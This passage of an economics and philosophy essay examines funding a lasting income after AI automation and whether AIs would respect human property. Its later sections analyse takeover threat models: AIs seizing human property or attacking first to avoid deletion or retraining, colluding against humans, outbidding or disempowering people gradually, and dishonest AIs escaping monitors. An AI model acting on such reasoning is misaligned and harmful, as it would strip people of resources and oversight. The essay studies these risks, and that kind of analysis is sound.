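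Someone who wanted capital could buy it with her basic income, so a government needs a reason to hand out shares instead of cash. Trammell and Ho suggest that people might save too little because they are used to being able to work. They also think that widespread ownership could protect everyone from domination by a few rich people, and that a large fund could invest in private companies that small savers can't buy into. Nozick would reject the first reason as a ground for coercion, because he holds that nobody may force a person to do something for her own good.

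### What a lasting income would cost

Suppose a person wants to spend $20,000 a year forever and earns a 5 per cent return. Like the rentier in the earlier example, she needs more capital if her living costs keep rising. The amount is

W = S / (r − g)

where W is her endowment, S is her first year's spending, r is the rate of return and g is the yearly rise in prices. The table compares the result with the average person's present wealth. Households own roughly $500 trillion after subtracting their debts, or about $62,500 for each of 8 billion people.

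| Yearly rise in the price of necessities | Endowment needed | Multiple of average wealth today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400,000 | 6 |
| 1% | $500,000 | 8 |
| 3% | $1,000,000 | 16 |
| 4% | $2,000,000 | 32 |
| 5% or more | No amount is enough | |

A person who received $400,000 would run out of money after about 26 years if prices rose by 3 per cent a year. If everyone shared today's wealth equally, each person could spend about $3,100 a year with steady prices, or $1,250 if the price of necessities rose by 3 per cent a year.

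No other scheme could pay everyone $20,000 a year today either, because that would take $160 trillion and the world produces only about $120 trillion. If output grew tenfold, the same payments would take 13 per cent of it. These plans therefore depend on AI making the world much richer, as well as on dividing the gains.

A fixed payment would fall behind as the economy grew. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests tying a basic income to total output or total capital. Korinek and Stiglitz propose adjusting it to the prices of scarce factors instead. If output grew tenfold while land rents grew thirtyfold, an income tied to output would pay for only a third as much land as before, while one tied to rents would still pay for the same plot. Owning land would give the same protection without anyone needing to forecast its rent.

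### Funds and accounts proposed in 2025 and 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act of June 2026 is the largest of the recent American proposals. According to *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (IANS, 2026), it would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a public fund under a seven-member commission. The government would also gain seats on the companies' boards. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) gives the fund's estimated value as $7 trillion and its first dividend as 5 per cent, or $1,000 for each American.

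That amounts to about $20,000 of capital per person, a twentieth of the $400,000 endowment. The fund would have to be worth around $140 trillion to pay each person $20,000 a year at the same rate. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that some of the money would go to housing and other public needs, which could leave less for dividends.

Senator Bernie Sanders' *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* cites the funds that Norway and Alaska built from oil revenue. Norway's is worth more than $2 trillion, or roughly $360,000 for each of the country's about 5.6 million people, which is nearly the $400,000 in the first row of the table. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) describes a sovereign wealth fund as one that invests a state's surplus revenue. Norway buys its shares from willing sellers,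 but Sanders would require companies to hand theirs over.

Other politicians have proposed less drastic measures. Broadband Breakfast's *Gavin Newsom Proposes AI Equity Fund with Only a Few Details* (2026) describes the California governor's plan for a federal fund that would own a large stake in the AI economy and support displaced workers. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announces a bill that would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay for a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) reports that President Trump had already ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, and that the leaders of three large AI companies had called for direct payments to Americans.

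Congress has adopted a small form of basic capital. A July 2025 law created Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, and the government deposits $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. At a 5 per cent return, the deposit grows to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, enough to yield $120 a year. If AI raised returns to 30 per cent, the deposit would grow to about $112,000. The accounts could therefore matter a great deal to children who had them before such a boom, but people born before 2025 receive no government deposit.

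### Taxing earnings and taking shares

Nozick thought that taxing earnings from labour was "on a par with forced labor". He reasoned that if the state takes what someone earns in five hours, it is as if the state had made her work those hours for somebody else. After full automation, few people would have such earnings to tax. A shareholder does not work for her dividends, but in Nozick's theory she would still have sufficient grounds to object to a tax on them, because she owns the shares and nobody may take the income from them without her consent.

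The argument about labour would apply to AIs that had rights and kept their own wages. An AI that worked all 8,760 hours of the year and paid a tenth of its wages in tax would spend 876 of those hours working for human retirees.

A small tax is no more acceptable to Nozick than a large one. Suppose output grew a hundredfold, to $12,000 trillion a year. A 1.3 per cent tax on it would pay every human $20,000 a year. The owners would hardly notice the loss, and billions of people might starve without the money, but the tax would still violate a side-constraint. Nozick could allow it only under the exception for catastrophes that he left open, or by showing that the owners owed the money for some other reason.

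Korinek and Lockwood (2026) separate the normal return to capital, the minimum an investor needs to invest at all, from rents, the returns above that minimum. Suppose a company would have built a data centre for a return of 8 per cent and earns 30 per cent. The state could tax away the extra 22 points without stopping the project, but taxing the first 8 would discourage people from building. Nozick does not draw this distinction, and would say that the owner is as entitled to the 22 points as Chamberlain is to his quarters.

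Profits may also be an unreliable source of money. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) examines how capable AI would have to become for its profits to fund a basic income, even if no new jobs appeared. It finds that stronger competition raises this threshold significantly because it reduces companies' profits. Competition also lowers prices, but this only helps people who have income to spend.

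Sanders's fund would take ownership as well as income. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and IANS reports that the Congressional Research Service expects possible constitutional challenges. If the government bought the shares at market price, shareholders who wanted to sell would have no complaint, but taxpayers would have to supply $7 trillion. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, do not rule out taking the stock but argue that there are better ways to reach the senator's goals. (The Sanders who co-wrote that article is the data scientist Nathan Sanders.)

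For someone who accepts taxation, the fund has an advantage over a yearly tax because the public would keep its shares if the companies moved or grew. But the fund would give politicians power over the companies that everyone depended on. Individual endowments would spread that power more widely, but most shareholders would own too little to have good reason to study how a company was run.

### Debts for past wrongs

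Some defenders of the fund say AI companies already owe the public money. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) gives as Sanders's first reason that companies trained their models on writing and other work that everyone else produced, so they should pay for it. If they took the work unjustly, Nozick's principle of rectification would support a payment.

It is hard to show that AI companies took something. A company that trains a model on a novel leaves the novelist with her manuscript and her copies. It violated her rights only if she has a right to control what others learn from her book. Without that right, the company did what a baker does when he learns from tasting a rival's bread. Taking is easier to show when the company pirated the books. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded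 from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

That money goes to particular authors and publishers for particular books. A fund that paid every American $1,000 a year would give someone who had never published anything as much as a novelist, and would give nothing to a novelist in Nigeria. Rectification also ends when the debtor has paid the debt, so it fits a one-time endowment better than a permanent income.

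Even AIs that have never violated anyone's rights could owe people a great deal if the property they bought from humans had been unjustly taken in the past. Suppose soldiers drove a family off its farm a century ago, and an AI bought the farm last year from an innocent owner. The AI has done nothing wrong, but it may not have good title, because the seller could not pass on a right he never had. The family's descendants might then have a claim to the land or its value.

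Nozick knew that nobody could trace most such histories. He suggested that victims of past injustice and their descendants might be especially common among the worst-off, so a rough rule might be to make that group as well off as possible, though he wasn't sure this was the right rule. He thought introducing "socialism as the punishment for our sins" would go too far, but that past wrongs might justify a more extensive state for a while. A one-off distribution of capital before automation could be one such temporary measure, but defending it this way would require evidence that poverty today largely results from past injustice.

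### Rent on what nobody made

The proviso gives landless people a separate claim, but only if owners have left them below the baseline. In the earlier example, Ana could have lived on the equivalent of $800 a year in a world without property. At a 5 per cent return, a single payment of $16,000 would supply that income forever if prices stayed the same. Paying that to all 8 billion people would cost $128 trillion, about a quarter of the world's present wealth, though most people are above the baseline and could claim nothing.

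The $20,000 per person in Sanders's fund would be more than enough, but it would come from the wrong people. Under the proviso, AI companies would owe compensation only for the natural resources they had helped to put out of other people's reach, not for the software, brands and chips they own. Every farmer and property company that had helped to do the same would also owe compensation.

Left-libertarians would collect rent from everyone who held more than an equal share of natural resources. This would not penalize anyone for working or investing, and owners could not avoid it by moving their land abroad. But Trammell and Patel point out that such a tax cannot raise more than the resources earn. If a field brings in $1,000 a year and the tax is $1,100, nobody will want to own it. Natural resources earn 5 per cent of world income today, so at that share they could provide at most $6 trillion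 a year, or $750 per person, which is close to Ana's $800 but far below $20,000.

The rent would become a good income only if natural resources came to earn much more, which is also when people without land would need it most. A fund that owned land and mineral rights could start small and grow as the danger of displacement grew. Norway's fund began with oil, which nobody had made, so a left-libertarian could approve of part of its origin but would still ask why 5.6 million Norwegians should keep all of it. Divided among everyone on Earth, the fund's $2 trillion would come to about $250 each.

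Korinek and Stiglitz describe shorter patents as another way to help, one that Nozick could partly accept. A shorter patent lets competitors use an invention sooner, which lowers prices for everyone, and it also weakens the incentive to invent machines that replace workers. Nozick ties a patent's length to how soon others would have made the discovery, so he could accept patents of a few months if AIs could independently reproduce most inventions that quickly. Someone with no income would gain little, since he could not afford the cheaper goods either.

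### Gifts and bargains

Nozick allows gifts of any size. In December 2025, Michael and Susan Dell pledged $6.25 billion to put $250 into the accounts of 25 million American children. If a future AI economy were a thousand times as large as today's, a few generous owners could support everyone. But recipients would have no right to demand the money, so a donor could change her mind about a future gift without violating anyone's rights.

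People could do better by bargaining while they still owned nearly everything, because AIs would have to get their first property from someone. A human owner might lend an AI its first machines in return for 5 per cent of everything it ever earned, and Nozick would let her enforce that contract. If every AI had signed one, human income could not fall below 5 per cent of AI earnings, however fast the AIs grew or however little they spent.

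But an AI would prefer an owner who asked for 4 per cent, and another owner might ask for 3. Human owners could agree to ask for at least 5, but they could not use force against anyone who asked for less without having signed the agreement. If a copy of an AI is a new person, the original's signature does not bind it, so the AI's contract would also have to forbid the original from making any copy that had not first accepted the same terms.

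### Insurance against mass automation

Hanson has long recommended that workers buy insurance against losing their jobs to machines all at once. His plan needs no insurance company. Someone defines the event, such as the share of adults in the labour force falling from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in less than ten years, before a set date. An investor then splits an ordinary asset into two tickets.

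Suppose a share in a global index fund costs $100 and is split into two tickets. One turns into the share if mass automation happens by a set date, and the other turns into the share if it doesn't. Together the tickets are worth as much as the share, so if traders price the first at $10, the second costs $90. A worker buys the first. An investor who doubts that mass automation will happen by then buys the second, and if he is right, he gets the share at a discount. The worker doesn't have to worry that an insurer will go bankrupt, because the share already exists. The price of her ticket would also give everyone a rough estimate of how likely mass automation is.

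This plan is the easiest for a libertarian to accept because every step is a voluntary trade. Hanson thinks current regulations may prevent people from selling such tickets to workers, and a libertarian would want to repeal those rules. Employers and cities could also buy tickets for their workers or residents.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1 per cent yearly risk of losing it would cost about $300 a year, which is a fair price if the policy pays out one year's wages. But a worker whose job never came back would need $600,000 to replace her wage forever at a 5 per cent return, so the fair price would be about $6,000 a year, a fifth of her wage. If automation raised returns to 20 per cent, she would need only $150,000, and the price would fall to $1,500.

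The insurance might also fail to pay when people needed it. The event as defined would never happen if labour force participation took 15 years to fall, or if most people kept working for ten cents an hour. A definition based on wages would cover the second case, but no definition would help people too poor to buy tickets, or children born after machines had taken the jobs.

Korinek and Stiglitz explain why nobody sold such insurance long ago. To get a low premium, workers would have had to buy it before anyone thought AI was likely, but it is hard to write a contract about something nobody has invented. Inventors would have been the natural sellers, but they know more than workers about what is coming. Also, if they had promised away all their gains, they would have had little reason to invent anything.

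In an ideal market, people would buy this insurance before knowing whether they would become workers or inventors, and the winners would then compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore regard redistribution as a substitute for a missing market, and argue that free-market opponents of redistribution misunderstand their own ideal. Nozick could reply that the inventors never agreed to buy the insurance, and he does not let anyone take property merely because its owner would have agreed to give it up in a different situation.

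### Land that nobody may sell

Even generous endowments could disappear within a generation if people sold them. Korinek and Stiglitz propose a human "reservation", in which humans keep some of the land they now own and the law forbids them to transfer it to AIs. People could then go on using the land however expensive it became. Energy gets used up, so each person would instead hold a permanent right to a certain amount every year. A steady 2,000 watts for each of 8 billion people would come to about a hundredth of one per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

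The ban would stop trades that both sides wanted. In the earlier example, a person values her plot at $20,000, an AI values it at $50,000, and they agree on $30,000. Forbidding the sale would cost her $10,000 and the AI $20,000, by their own valuations. She may need the money for an operation. Nozick believed that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, so he would have little basis for objecting to the sale of her plot.

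The ban is meant to protect her grandchildren, who did not agree to the sale and, in an economy without wages, could not earn enough to buy the land back. Trammell and Patel likewise suggest that the law might have to limit how fast people spend the assets on which they and their heirs will depend forever. But in Nozick's theory, an inheritance is a gift, so a grandmother who spends everything on herself takes nothing that belongs to her grandchildren. Protecting them this way therefore means using force against someone who has wronged no one.

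A ban on sales would also have to cover long prepaid leases and borrowing against the land. If the owner could lease the plot to an AI for 99 years and collect all the rent in advance, her children would be no better off than if she had sold it. If she could borrow against it, a lender might end up with the income. Trammell and Ho mention that Americans may not borrow against their future social security payments, and a law to protect land would need a similar rule.

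A libertarian could get much the same result by limiting the rights people receive. A donor may put land into a trust that lets each generation use it but gives nobody the right to sell it. The heirs lose nothing, because they never had the right to sell. Landowners in much of the Western world once did this with fee tails, which kept land within a family, but Trammell and Patel note that most countries abolished them one to two centuries ago. A left-libertarian could similarly argue that if each newborn has a claim to a share of natural resources, a parent owns only her own share and cannot sell her child's.

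This would not work if the land were compensation for a wrong. A person may attach conditions to a gift, but not to money they owe. If AIs owed a family land because thieves had taken its ancestors' farm, the family would have the right to sell the land back to the AIs the next day.

Neighbours could also promise one another not to sell their land to AIs, and attach the promise to the land so that it bound later owners. If 950 of 1,000 households signed, the other 50 could still sell, and an AI might offer them very high prices. The signatories could not stop them by force, but their own children would at least inherit land that no single parent had been free to sell to an AI.

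The proviso could also protect the children by limiting what AIs may buy. If AIs may not acquire so much farmland that landless people fall below the baseline, a court could refuse to recognise an AI's purchase of the last fields, while leaving everyone free to sell to other humans. But the proviso would not stop earlier purchases, made while enough land remained, so most families might already have sold their land by the time it applied.

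## Whether human property titles would last

A trust, a portfolio of shares or a ban on selling land to AIs protects people only while someone enforces it. The AIs in the test case respect human property by assumption. If they became much stronger than people, they would need a reason to keep doing so. Even if they had one, property law could change until the titles they respected were worth little.

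### Why AIs might fear being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, recommends letting AIs own property and earn wages. He argues in five steps that human property titles would last even if AIs neither cared about people nor needed their work.

1. Every owner, human or AI, gains from secure property, because people and AIs work and invest more when they expect to keep the results.
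2. If AIs seized everything humans owned, other owners would learn that the strong may take from the weak.
3. Most AIs could become weak themselves when better AIs arrive.
4. Frightened AIs would invest less, or refuse to work for the AIs that might rob them, and this would cost more than the human property was worth.
5. AIs could not easily agree on a new rule that protected all of them and left humans out.

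Therefore AIs would leave human property alone, even if humans did no work and lived entirely on investments.

Assadi compares humans to Alaskans, who own property worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and would win any war that followed. Each American outside Alaska would receive about $3,000, but nobody's property would be safe afterwards.

He says the argument works only under certain conditions. There must be many AIs, since a single all-powerful one would have nobody to fear. They must gain power gradually, so that they come to depend on the existing property system before they can do without people. In January 2026 he put the chance of an explosion in AI capability driven by software alone at 5 to 10 per cent. The AIs must also be imperfect at coordinating, or they could agree to rob humans but not one another. Assadi expects such agreements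 to be hard to trust, because AIs can hide information and cannot easily bind their future selves. If they built another AI to enforce a treaty, one side might secretly give it a back door.

We can estimate how much risk of later ruin would deter AIs from seizing human property. Suppose humans own a fraction s of all wealth, and a seizure would raise every AI's chance of later losing everything by p. Without the seizure, the AIs own 1 − s. With it, they can expect to own 1 − p, so they gain only if p is less than s. An added risk of 80 per cent would not deter them when humans own 90 per cent of everything, but 3 per cent would be enough when humans own 2 per cent, as they did after 200 years in the earlier example. Fear of ruin therefore protects people least at the beginning, when they own the most, although at that stage AIs may still need human workers or be unable to win a fight.

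Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized factories and crops and the economy collapsed. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from almost everyone.

England in the 1530s is a closer comparison. Henry VIII's government closed some 800 religious houses, whose monks and nuns lived largely on rents, and took their land under acts of Parliament. The closures helped provoke a rebellion in the north, but many other landowners bought the land from the Crown, evidently not expecting to lose their own. Many of the monks received pensions, so they did not lose everything.

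### Who counts as useless

In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the AI researcher Daniel Filan challenged the argument by suggesting that AIs could easily distinguish owners who still do useful work from those who do none. If AIs took property only from those who do none, the productive owners would have no reason to stop working.

Assadi replied that useful AIs will not stay useful. He imagined three types of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the best. Type A AIs may do valuable work now, but better models will one day replace them, leaving them, like humans, with savings and no job, so they would not want a rule that the useless lose everything.

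Filan thought continued AI progress was plausible, but said that AIs might be easier to upgrade than people and that the best AIs might never become obsolete. Assadi answered that weaker AIs could still go on strike if they saw humans robbed. Filan then imagined that the best AIs did 60 per cent of the work and weaker ones did the rest. The best AIs might kill the strikers and run copies of themselves on the strikers' computers. Assadi replied that the strikers could destroy those computers first. He added that an economy might always need small, cheap AIs for simple jobs, so the victors would have to build more.

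AIs could also adopt a rule that protected the property of all AIs but not of humans. An AI could then retire safely once it became obsolete. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, expected something like this in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that if 20 superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, they would obviously cooperate with one another and not with us.

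Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world this way, since many AIs would work in organisations alongside people. He thinks the division becomes more likely if humans deny AIs rights, because AIs would then share a grievance. He also points out that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though the seller could not understand how Amazon coordinates its business. But courts and police protect the seller, and Amazon does not control them.

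Seizures of property have sometimes stayed confined to one group. In the 1830s, Georgia distributed Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery, and the settlers could buy and sell it with little fear that theirs would be seized too. Assadi argues that removing the Cherokees was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate. However, this harm didn't arise from white landowners fearing for their own property. A settler knew he would never become a Cherokee, whereas an AI may know that it will become obsolete. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AIs expect the next seizure to target anyone who is obsolete, including AIs, or only humans.

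Filan also worried about a chain reaction, in which one AI seizing human property would make the next seizure more likely. If each of 100 independent AIs had a 0.5 per cent chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try is 39 per cent. With 1,000 AIs, it is over 99 per cent. Assadi hoped that AIs would police one another to protect the system. He put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if humanity followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if it did not.

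### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have property and contract rights, but they rely on trade between AIs and humans. Under current law, a company may delete or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first, and so do humans who expect this. Attacking here means trying to permanently disempower the other side. They use these payoffs to illustrate the problem.

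| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

Contracts would let humans and AIs trade many times. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, each gains 5,001 after 1,667 trades, slightly more than either could get from a surprise attack. Peace then becomes a stable outcome. Mutual attack is also stable, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help by showing each side that the other intends to trade.

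The calculation gives a trade in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later trades would generally just mean more of them were needed. But if each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, less than the AI would gain by attacking. Trading is the better choice with these payoffs only if the value falls by less than 0.06 per cent per trade. Later trades could be worth less because the AI is impatient or because human work is becoming less useful to it.

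Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once human labour is worth nothing to AIs. People could still sell land and other resources, but only until these ran out. After that, Assadi's argument would be needed, since it covers humans who have nothing to offer.

The destruction a war would cause can also deter both sides from starting one. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each expects to get 40 per cent by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. But if the AIs had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, they would expect to get about 98 per cent by fighting, so humans could safely keep only about 2 per cent.

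### Bargains between unequal partners

Other recent models cover cases where one side is far stronger. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. The AI would rather steal the zinc than buy it, but it buys if humans can credibly threaten to punish theft.

Thompson then takes away the humans' advantages one at a time. If humans cannot punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, the first AI must limit its theft or lose its producers. If they are trapped, a patient AI still takes only part of what they make, because people who lose everything produce less the next year. Even an AI with no lasting stake in human output might pay in advance for goods people have not made yet, since it cannot steal them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither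 punish the AI nor flee, and the AI is short-sighted.

This is reassuring only while humans produce something the AI wants. If its robots can mine zinc more cheaply than people can, it loses nothing when people flee or stop working. The patient AI in Thompson's model is like a farmer who keeps his cows healthy for their milk. But someone who lives off a mine he owns and has no job produces nothing, so the AI could take the mine without reducing his future output.

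Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether a peaceful bargain would leave humans as well off as they were before AI. In his model, humans and AIs divide a fixed stock of resources. Let h be the share that humans need to live as well as before, and let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without human help. Let γ be the fraction of its output that the AI would lose in a conflict if bargaining failed. An AI that does not care about people will agree to leave them better off than before only if

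h < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose AI has made resources so productive that humans need only 5 per cent of them. If the AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without human help, it would do better to leave humans that share than to take it. If it would lose only 3 per cent, and nothing from a conflict, it would gain by taking the share. If it would also lose 4 per cent in a conflict, its total loss would be 7 per cent, so a bargain that leaves humans the 5 per cent they need becomes possible again. Even then, humans might get less than they need if the AI had most of the bargaining power.

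Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it needs humans less and the damage humans can do becomes small compared with what AI produces. Even without a war, people can end up worse off than before because AIs outbid them for land and energy.

Economic growth would make people cheap to support, but it would not give an indifferent AI a reason to support them. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2024 essay by comparing the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on Earth to $77 of a billionaire's $170 billion. The billionaire could easily spare the $77, but he wouldn't necessarily give it away.

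Once the AI needs no human help and would lose nothing in a conflict, people depend on how much it cares about them. Let α be the weight it puts on human welfare, where 1 means it cares about nothing else, and let k be its output per unit of resources. Mohseni shows that α must be at least kh/(kh + 0.63). If h is 5 per cent, the minimum is 0.44 when k is 10 and 0.99 when k is 1,000. These figures depend on his formula for human welfare, and the minimum need not rise if h falls as fast as k grows. An AI with easily satisfied goals might also not want what humans have.

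Most of Mohseni's results treat all AIs as one party, so they leave out each AI's fear that its own property would be seized next. But γ could include the effects of that fear. If seizing human property made AIs distrust one another, their loss would grow with the AI economy, unlike the damage that humans could do themselves. On this reading, Assadi and Mohseni disagree about how large γ would be once humans were idle and weak. For human titles to last, the AIs would have to lose more by seizing human property than the share of resources that humans need, which is 5 per cent of AI output in the example.

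Mohseni also considers competition between different AIs. Suppose honest AIs leave humans 5 per cent of resources, while dishonest ones take that share and grow faster. If monitors catch a dishonest AI 10 per cent of the time and take 40 per cent of its resources, its expected penalty is 4 per cent, less than the 5 per cent it gains, so dishonesty spreads. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, they become less reliable as dishonesty becomes more common.

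### Taking property by changing the law

Lawyers often describe property as a bundle of rights. The owner of a field may use it, keep others off it, rent it out, sell it and leave it to her children. Lawmakers can change any one of these rights without changing the others. English and American lawyers once held that a landowner owned all the air above her land. After aeroplanes arrived, American law opened the upper air to everyone, and most landowners received no compensation.

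People could lose their land to taxes. Suppose a family grows $1,000 worth of food a year on its own land, and an AI would pay $5,000 a year to put solar panels there. A tax of half the market rent would be $2,500 a year, more than the family's crops are worth. The family could rent out the land and keep the other $2,500, but it would then have to buy its food at market prices. If the tax took all the rent, renting out the land would leave the family with no income from it. If the family didn't pay the tax, the government could sell the land to collect it.

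Courts already distinguish such a sale from robbery. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled on the case of Geraldine Tyler, who owed about $15,000 in property tax, interest and penalties. Her county had sold her flat for $40,000 and kept all the money. The court held that the county could not keep the extra $25,000, but accepted that it could sell her home to collect what she owed.

AI landowners would owe the same tax, but they could pay it from their wages. The government might also spend the money on power stations and chip factories that were more useful to AIs than to people. If it divided the money equally among humans instead, the tax could make them richer.

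AIs' fear of becoming the next targets might stop some of these laws. An AI that voted for a crushing land tax would have to worry about paying it after it retired. But a law can formally apply to everyone without ever affecting an AI. A 100 per cent inheritance tax would transfer all privately owned human property to the state within a lifetime or so, and AIs that did not die would never pay it.

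Salib and Goldstein discuss a similar danger to AIs, whose property rights would mean little if human governments taxed them heavily enough. They note that few governments tax foreign companies this heavily, even though the companies cannot vote, because doing so would destroy the benefits of trading with them. Idle human landowners would not have this protection if their land was just as useful under other owners.

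Theft legally means taking property unlawfully, so a valid tax is not theft. Nozick would still say the land tax violates the family's rights unless the family had agreed to it or owed the money for some other reason. He held that groups have no rights beyond those of their members, so a trillion AIs could not gain the right to take the farm by voting if no single AI had that right.

Letting the family vote would not change this. Nozick describes a slave whose master gradually gives him more freedom and then hands control to his 10,000 other slaves, who decide everything by vote. Eventually they let the slave vote too. Nozick asks at what point he stopped being a slave. If 8 billion humans voted alongside 8 trillion AIs, humans would have about 0.1 per cent of the votes.

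Left-libertarians could defend the land tax as rent on natural resources. Nozick later suggested, in *The Examined Life* (1989), limiting bequests to what people had added to their own inheritances. Under that rule, in an economy without wages, a family that lived on inherited capital and spent all the returns would have nothing to pass on.

### How states could stop serving people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs take over these roles, the pressure to keep people satisfied weakens, even if nobody plans it and no AI rebels.

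Most US federal revenue in 2024 came from personal income and payroll taxes. If nearly all of it came from AI companies instead, officials would have more reason to please those companies than to keep citizens healthy and employed. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose rulers often depend less on their citizens' consent.

Suppose a county needs money and offers an AI company lower taxes to build a data centre there. A neighbouring county offers a better deal, so the first cuts the company's taxes again and raises taxes on homes. Meanwhile, voters read news written by AIs, and politicians ask AIs to draft laws that few people understand. Each decision is legal and may look sensible, but after many such decisions, families can no longer afford to stay in their homes.

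Elections would slow this, since people could vote out officials who raised taxes on homes. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the changes to reinforce one another, because those with economic power can influence both politics and what voters believe. Mohseni notes that if AIs remain tools, the danger comes from the people who control them, and everyone else depends on how much those people care about others.

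### Obeying the law and respecting rights

An engineer who wanted AIs to respect property could train them to obey the law or to honour natural rights, which people have whatever the law says. Salib and Goldstein mention a proposal of the first kind, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, to train AIs to be motivated to comply with the law. The two kinds of AI would often behave differently. The table uses Nozick's version of natural rights.

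| Situation | AI that obeys the law | AI that honours Nozick's rights |
|---|---|---|
| A new tax takes people's farms | Helps collect it | Refuses to help |
| A tax on AI wealth feeds people without property | Pays it | Considers it unjust unless it owes the money |
| The law forbids people to sell their last land to AIs | Does not buy | Considers the ban unjust |
| The law forbids AIs to buy political influence | Complies | Considers the ban unjust |
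| AIs outbid people for food | Allows it unless a law forbids it | Allows it unless the proviso applies |

While people control the law, an AI that obeys it protects them better than one that follows only a rule against aggression. Such a rule doesn't require an AI to pay for food, leave some land alone or stay out of politics, but people can pass laws that do. Salib and Goldstein would also have the law forbid AIs from improving their own capabilities without human oversight.

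An AI that obeys the law becomes dangerous once people have lost control of the law, because it would enforce whatever replaced those protections. An AI that honours Nozick's rights would then be safer for people who own homes, farms or shares, since it would not take them even if people voted for it to do so. It would offer little to people who own nothing, beyond what they could claim under the proviso.

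The engineer might try to combine the two by training AIs to obey the law except when the law would take property that people need to live. These AIs would pay taxes that fund food for the hungry, but they would refuse to collect taxes that left people without enough to eat. She could not justify this rule by natural rights like Nozick's if AIs had those rights too, because taxing an AI's wealth would then be as unjust as taxing a family's farm. She would have to appeal instead to something such as people's need for food or a special concern for humans.
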